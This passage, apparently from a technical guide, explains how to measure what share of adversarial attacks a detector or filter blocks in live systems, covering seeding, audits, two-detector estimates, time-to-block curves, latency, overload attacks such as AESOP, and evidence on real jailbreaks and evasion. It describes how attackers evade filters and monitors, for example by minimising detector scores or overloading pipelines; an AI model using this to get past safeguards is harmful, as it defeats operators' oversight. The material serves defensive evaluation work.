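Of the 14 detectors, only *The Odds are Odd* and Jha's stayed within what known classifiers could do. Most developers had tested theirs against only a few fixed attacks.

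Raghuram's detector was tested against adaptive attacks, but its claimed robustness on MNIST extended to an ℓ2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes this large can often replace one digit with a real image of another, and a useful system has to accept real digits.

The classifiers in the last column date from 2019 to 2021. Any progress since then narrows the gaps, and it may have closed small ones such as the seven points for Feinman's detector. Closing the gap for Miller's detector would require the best classifier to have improved from 30% to 75%. A reader should compare a detector from 2025 or 2026 with the best current classifier at half the detector's budget. RobustBench's usual CIFAR-10 figures, at 8/255 and at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, apply directly to detectors that claim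 robustness at 16/255 or 1.0. For other budgets, someone has to attack the classifier again.

Results for defences with a mathematical proof closely match the theorem. One certified CIFAR-10 classifier has 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector has 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. These figures suggest that a reject option lets a defence withstand about twice the budget, and not much more. They are better evidence for this than the claims in the table, because no later attack can lower certified figures.

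### What the check cannot show

An implausible claim could still be true under the theorem, because the unlimited computing that g may need could make better classifiers possible. Tramèr doubts that computing would have this effect, because the evidence suggests that robustness depends more on the amount of training data. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. The classifier g uses the same training data as the detector, so a large improvement from searching alone would be surprising.

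A plausible claim can also be wrong. The Odds are Odd passes the check, yet Tramèr and colleagues reduced its detection rate to 0%.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjoining pixels that the attacker changes, does not. The theorem does not cover stateful detection, which relies on earlier queries, because f evaluates each input separately.

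## Measuring what share is blocked, and in time, in a live system

A tester knows which inputs in a test are attacks, but the operator of a live system knows only about the attacks that someone has noticed. Suppose the filter blocks 900 inputs in a month that reviewers confirm as attacks. The share blocked is

attacks blocked / (attacks blocked + attacks that got through),

and the operator has no count of the attacks that got through. If there were 100 of them, the filter blocked 90% of attacks. If there were 9,000, it blocked 9%, and the operator's records could look the same. Trends are just as ambiguous. When confirmed attacks fall from 900 to 450 the next month, attackers may have lost interest, or they may have found a way around the filter.

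Complaints from victims set an upper limit on the share of attacks blocked. If a bank's filter blocked 900 fraudulent payments and customers reported another 40, the filter blocked at most 95.7% (900 of 940). If only one victim in five complains, there were 200 successful frauds and the share is 81.8% (900 of 1,100). But many successful attacks produce no complaints, as when a moderation model labels a banned picture harmless and only people who want to see it do. Operators can estimate the number of successful attacks in three other ways, each with its own bias.

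### Planting known attacks

The operator can send attacks of its own through the live system and count how many get through, which is called seeding. If each planted attack gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that none of n gets through is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a defence misses 1% of attacks, the chance that it catches all of 300 planted attacks is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. An operator who plants 300 attacks and sees no misses can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n for n planted attacks, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. If 15 of the 300 get through, the estimated miss rate is 5%, and the true rate probably lies between 3% and 8%.

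These limits hold only for the kind of attack the operator planted. Testing with 300 images made with the one-step gradient attack doesn't measure what share of adversarial patches the defence blocks. The planted images also have to differ, because 300 near-copies of one image amount to little more than a single trial.

A realistic variety of seeds can still give the wrong average if their proportions differ from those of real attacks. A filter that catches 99% of old attacks and 50% of new ones will catch 89% of the seeds if four fifths of them are old, but only 60% of real attacks if four fifths of those are new. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which presents a dated collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, notes that successful jailbreaks spread as users share them, and that most test collections have no dates. If an operator never renews the seeds, the test will measure the filter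 only against old attacks.

Seeding has an advantage over a laboratory test because it covers the whole route from upload to action, including failures caused by an overloaded queue or a tired reviewer. For this to work, the seeds must arrive through ordinary accounts, and reviewers must not be able to recognise them. The operator also needs a hidden list of the seeds so that a final check can stop any that get through before they do harm.

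### Auditing accepted inputs

In a random audit, reviewers closely examine a random sample of the inputs that the filter accepted and count the attacks. This can reveal kinds of attack that the operator has never thought of, but the sample has to be large.

The service described earlier receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector flags 86 of the attacks and 1,000 benign inputs. The 14 missed attacks are spread among 998,914 accepted inputs, or one in about 71,000. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, reviewers must examine about 214,000 accepted inputs. At one minute each, that is about 500 working days for one person. Estimating the number of misses to within 30% requires finding about 43 of them, which means reviewing around three million inputs.

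A smaller audit that finds no attacks is almost useless here. If reviewers check 3,000 accepted inputs and find none, the operator can conclude only that fewer than about one in 1,000 accepted inputs is an attack. The system could still be missing up to 1,000 attacks a day while catching 86, so its detection rate could be anywhere from 8% to 100%.

Reviewers find more attacks if they concentrate on suspicious inputs. Suppose 10 of the 14 missed attacks are among the 10,000 inputs that scored just below the threshold. Checking 1,000 of these each day finds one attack a day on average, compared with one every 71 days for a daily sample of the same size from all accepted inputs. Since reviewers check a tenth of this group, each attack they find there counts as ten when they estimate the total. They still have to sample the remaining inputs, because an adaptive attacker who minimises the detector's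 score will produce inputs that score far below the threshold, outside this group.

Reviewers' errors matter more than usual because real attacks are so rare. If a reviewer mistakes one benign input in 10,000 for an attack, an audit of 214,000 inputs that finds three real attacks also produces about 21 false alarms. A second person should therefore check every input labelled an attack.

### Comparing two detectors

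An operator can estimate the number of attacks by running two detectors on the same traffic. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose detector A flags 60 confirmed attacks, detector B flags 50, and 30 of these are the same. A caught 30 of B's 50, or 60%. If A catches 60% of all attacks, its own 60 imply a total of 100:

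estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together the detectors caught 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different attacks, or 80% of the estimated total. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total between about 84 and 116, and the share caught between 69% and 95%.

The estimate assumes that the attacks A misses are no harder for B to catch than any others. If both detectors tend to miss the same attacks, 80% is too high. For example, if there were another 100 attacks that neither detector could catch, the counts of 60, 50 and 30 would stay the same, but the detectors would have caught only 80 of 200 attacks, or 40%. Tests by He and colleagues suggest this is a realistic worry, since examples built to fool one image detector often fooled another of quite different design.

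False alarms cause an error in the opposite direction. If 10 of A's 60 flags and 10 of B's 50 were benign inputs, and none of these were among the 30 shared flags, the correct total is 50 × 40 / 30, or about 67. The operator has to confirm that the flagged inputs are adversarial before using the formula.

The method works best with detectors that rely on different evidence, such as one that examines pixels and one that examines the sender's behaviour. User complaints cannot serve as the second detector if users complain only about successful attacks, because the two lists would then never overlap.

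### Blocks that come too late

A flag protects the system only if it takes effect before a person or machine acts on the model's output. For a car, the deadline is when the brakes engage. For a moderation system, it is when another user can first see the picture, and for a bank, it is when the payment can no longer be recalled. For an AI agent, it is when the agent runs a command, which may be long before the user reads its answer.

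Suppose 1,000 attacks reach a system with the following results:

| Outcome | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Flagged before the system acted on the output | 650 |
| Flagged afterwards | 250 |
| Never flagged | 100 |

The detection rate is 90% (900 of 1,000 attacks), but the system blocked only 65% (650) in time. A developer who reports 90% as the filter's success rate is including 250 attacks that succeeded.

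In live use, the operator can count the 650 attacks flagged in time and the 250 flagged too late from the logs, and has to estimate only the 100 that went unnoticed. The operator can therefore calculate from the logs alone that 72% of the flags came in time. If 600 attacks actually went unnoticed, the detection rate falls from 90% to 60% and the share blocked in time from 65% to 43%.

The logs should record when the block took effect, since that can be later than the flag. If a detector flags a frame after 40 milliseconds and the message takes another 30 to reach the brakes, the block takes effect at 70 milliseconds, which is too late if the car acts on the false output at 60.

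An operator can avoid late flags by making the system wait for the filter's verdict, but this delays every benign input too. Most systems would need a time limit and, as with a quarantine queue, a rule for inputs that still have no verdict when the limit expires.

Late flags still have some value against attacks that unfold over time. OWASP notes that investigation or throttling can greatly reduce the damage from these attacks, for instance by limiting how much data an attacker extracts, but that delayed or manual responses are less effective against fast attacks.

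### Time-to-block curves

The share of attacks blocked by a single deadline doesn't show how quickly the filter blocked them. A time-to-block curve shows what share remains unblocked after each length of time, so the operator can read off the result for any deadline. In practice, the curve is harder to draw because some attacks are still unblocked when observation ends, and the operator knows only that blocking them would have taken longer.

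Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a study. Their usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ) over all blocking times tⱼ up to t.

Here S(t) is the share of attacks still unblocked after time t, dⱼ is the number blocked at time tⱼ, and nⱼ is the number still unblocked and under observation just before tⱼ.

For example, an operator plants 100 attacks at different times of day and stops recording at midnight. Forty are blocked after one hour. The records of another 20 end after one hour because the operator planted them an hour before midnight, which leaves 40 under observation. After two hours, ten of these are blocked and the records of another ten end.

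| Hours since arrival | Under observation | Blocked | Share still unblocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36 |

The system therefore blocks an estimated 64% of such attacks within three hours. Dividing the 54 known blocks by 100 gives only 54%, because doing so counts the 30 incomplete records as failures.

The average delay is also easy to get wrong. The 54 blocked attacks took an average of 1.33 hours to block. If the time that the other attacks spent unblocked is also counted, using the area under the curve, the average is 2.05 hours within the first three. Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, study detectors that raise an alarm when the behaviour of a data stream changes. They prove that cutting records short makes both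 kinds of average too low, and that the average that leaves out undetected cases is off by at least as much as the other.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that when an observation ends is unrelated to how soon the filter would have blocked the attack. A cutoff at midnight meets this condition, but the condition fails when the detector itself decides to stop watching. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) tests a detector for accounts in influence campaigns that can either flag an account or pass it as benign. A pass ends the observation, and the detector passes the harmless-looking accounts that it would have been slowest to flag. The paper therefore presents its curve as a description of the test, not as an unbiased estimate of how many accounts would escape.

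Attacks that have already succeeded also need to be counted separately from incomplete records. Suppose a system blocks 40 of 100 attacks in the first hour and then acts on 40 of the others. In the second hour, it blocks 10 of the remaining 20. If the operator treats the 40 successful attacks as incomplete records, the formula gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70% blocked, although the system blocked only 50 of the 100 in time.

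Survival analysis can also measure the attacker's progress. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, defines a model's time to failure under attack as

total attack time / number of failures.

If an attack program runs for 600 seconds and fools the model 30 times, the time to failure is 20 seconds. An operator can compare this figure, which measures how long the model withstands an attack, with the time a filter takes to block one. A detector that needs five minutes to notice a search for adversarial examples is too slow if the search usually succeeds in 20 seconds. The comparison makes sense only if the attacker has to run the search on the operator's service.

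For jailbreaks, the number of attempts can be more informative than the time taken. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the share of harmful requests for which testers have found a working jailbreak after one strategy, two strategies and so on, and summarises the plot by the area under it. Testers might jailbreak two models on half the requests within five strategies, succeeding at the first strategy on one model and only at the fifth on the other. The final success rate would be 50% for both, but the areas would be 2.5 and 0.5.

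### Delay as a cost and a target

The time a filter takes depends heavily on the hardware. Starosta, Allen and Varma (2025), in *Collaborative Research by Microsoft and NVIDIA on Real-Time Immunity*, give figures for a language-model classifier that looks for malicious content in network traffic:

| Set-up | Delay per request, including the network | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | 1,239.67 ms | 0.81 |
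| Graphics processor (H100) | 17.8 ms | 57 |
| Graphics processor, optimised software | 7.67 ms | over 130 |

The two companies that built the system report a detection accuracy above 95% on adversarial benchmarks for the optimised version, but give no false positive rate. Their figures are for text requests, so an image filter may be faster or slower. They still show that the same kind of check can be fast enough in one set-up and too slow in another. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to check each frame. A check that takes 17.8 milliseconds fits within that time, while one that takes 1.24 seconds lasts as long as about 37 frames.

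The delay also grows as the filter approaches its capacity. If requests arrive at random and each occupies the classifier for 7.67 milliseconds, the average delay including the wait is about 20 milliseconds at 100 requests a second and about 97 milliseconds at 125. An operator who measures the delay when traffic is light will underestimate the delay at busy times.

A claim about a filter should therefore include two delay figures. The first is the time the filter adds to benign inputs under normal load, for which the operator should give both the average and the slowest 1%. The second is the longest the filter can take and still finish before the system acts. If a car has 100 milliseconds to react and its model needs 40, the filter and everything else must fit into the remaining 60.

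### Inputs designed to overload the pipeline

An attacker can deliberately make a system respond late. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) craft images that cause extra computation instead of a particular wrong answer. Their main test system monitors traffic. One model finds people and vehicles in each image, then passes the people to a face recogniser and the vehicles to a licence-plate reader that needs about 32 times as much computation per item. The attack changes each pixel value by up to 4% of its range, which makes the first model report hundreds of vehicles that aren't there, and the plate reader has to process every one.

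On a realistic version of the system with fully trained models, ten crafted images caused 9,315 plate readings, compared with six for the unaltered images. Throughput fell from 0.578 images a second to 0.006. Ignoring detections below 50% confidence hardly helped, because the attack produces high-confidence detections. Limiting the queues between the models raised throughput to between 0.291 and 0.396, but only by discarding about 96% of the detections. A full queue drops detections of real vehicles along with false ones, so the system would appear to run at a reasonable speed while missing most of the traffic.

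Li and colleagues also put three filters in front of the pipeline: random noise, a median filter, and a detector trained on 900 clean and 90 crafted images. The table shows throughput in images per second when some of 100 images were crafted. The attacked rows are averages over five runs.

| Crafted images | No filter | Noise | Median filter | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.662 | 0.648 | 0.633 | 0.664 |
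| 1 | 0.319 | 0.579 | 0.523 | 0.523 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.337 | 0.356 | 0.292 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.160 | 0.183 | 0.175 |

The detector caught eight of the ten crafted images, a true positive rate of 80%. Throughput still fell to 26% of normal, because each of the two missed images caused more than 900 plate readings. The slowest 1% of images took about 530 seconds, compared with 116 when none were crafted. The two missed images thus delayed many of the benign ones, and would also have delayed any safety check in the later stages.

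The average for a single crafted image combines two different outcomes. In three of the five runs, the detector caught the image and throughput was normal, at 0.66 or 0.67. In the other two, it missed the image and throughput fell to 0.30.

The test was small, on one graphics processor, and the attacker had full access to the models. When the researchers prepared the images on a related detector instead, the extra computation was much smaller, between 4 and 58 times the normal amount on five simpler pipelines. Those figures are less reliable because the pipelines included untrained models. On the other hand, the attacker apparently didn't try to evade the filters. The study suggests giving each branch of a pipeline a work budget based on its usual share of the traffic. Exceeding that budget would reveal an overload, and the rest of the system could keep running.

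### What is known of attacks on deployed systems

There is hardly any public evidence of how often real attackers use the methods that researchers test. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that resulted from adversarial examples, by which they meant the optimised inputs common in the research literature. They do not claim this proves that such attacks never happen. Like an operator's own logs, the database would not show a successful attack that nobody noticed.

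They also obtained data from a security company's live phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small set of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers have used for decades and that still worked. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. But this evidence covers only borderline cases. A page that the detector confidently classified as harmless would not have been among the 9,000, and careful optimisation is most likely to produce that kind of page.

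A 2021 contest also showed that attackers can evade a detector without gradients. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The attack with the fewest queries was not the fastest, as the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first.

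For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. The input-validity checks were more improvised and less robust than the models they protected.

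Some of their observations favour filters. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system, so a system that stops answering after several suspicious inputs has a real chance of interrupting them. Patching a separate guard was also quicker than patching the model, because other software often depended on the model's exact behaviour. In video, physical adversarial objects fooled the model in some frames but not others, and the researchers suggest using this flicker as a warning sign. The paper doesn't name the products or give any rates, so it can't show what share of attacks a filter stops.

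Later work has added little direct evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers may use trial and error instead of gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and co-workers for its statement that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, so this is not an independent finding.

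Jailbreaks are different, because people have published working examples for years. *JailbreaksOverTime* draws on saved copies of a website that listed current ones. An operator of a language model can therefore test a filter on attacks that people really used, and can train it on one month's attacks and test it on the next month's. This still leaves out jailbreaks that their inventors kept private.

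### How far laboratory rates carry over

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences which work only against attackers with limited knowledge have value, because such attackers are more common. But a detection rate measured on static gradient attacks is not a reliable estimate of the rate against attackers who use simple methods. A detector trained on faint pixel changes may miss a page or picture that looks unlike anything in its training data. Most of the phishing pages that the company's detector could not classify confidently were of this kind. Simple attacks also fall outside the usual perturbation budgets, so robust accuracy at 8/255 is not a lower bound on the live detection rate.

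Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that researchers often study models in isolation, while in practice models are parts of larger systems. The share of attacks that a new filter adds to the total blocked therefore depends on what the rest of the system already stops. Suppose the earlier layers stop 900 of 1,000 attacks, and the filter caught 90% of attacks in the laboratory. If its misses are unrelated to those of the earlier layers, it stops 90 of the remaining 100, and the total rises to 99%. If the attacks that pass the earlier layers are also the ones the filter misses, it stops none and the total stays at 90%. Only a test of the whole system can show which case is closer to the truth.

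Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several such layers. The first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message made the difference. The delay slows the search for a message that gets through, but any spam that users can see in the meantime counts as blocked too late.
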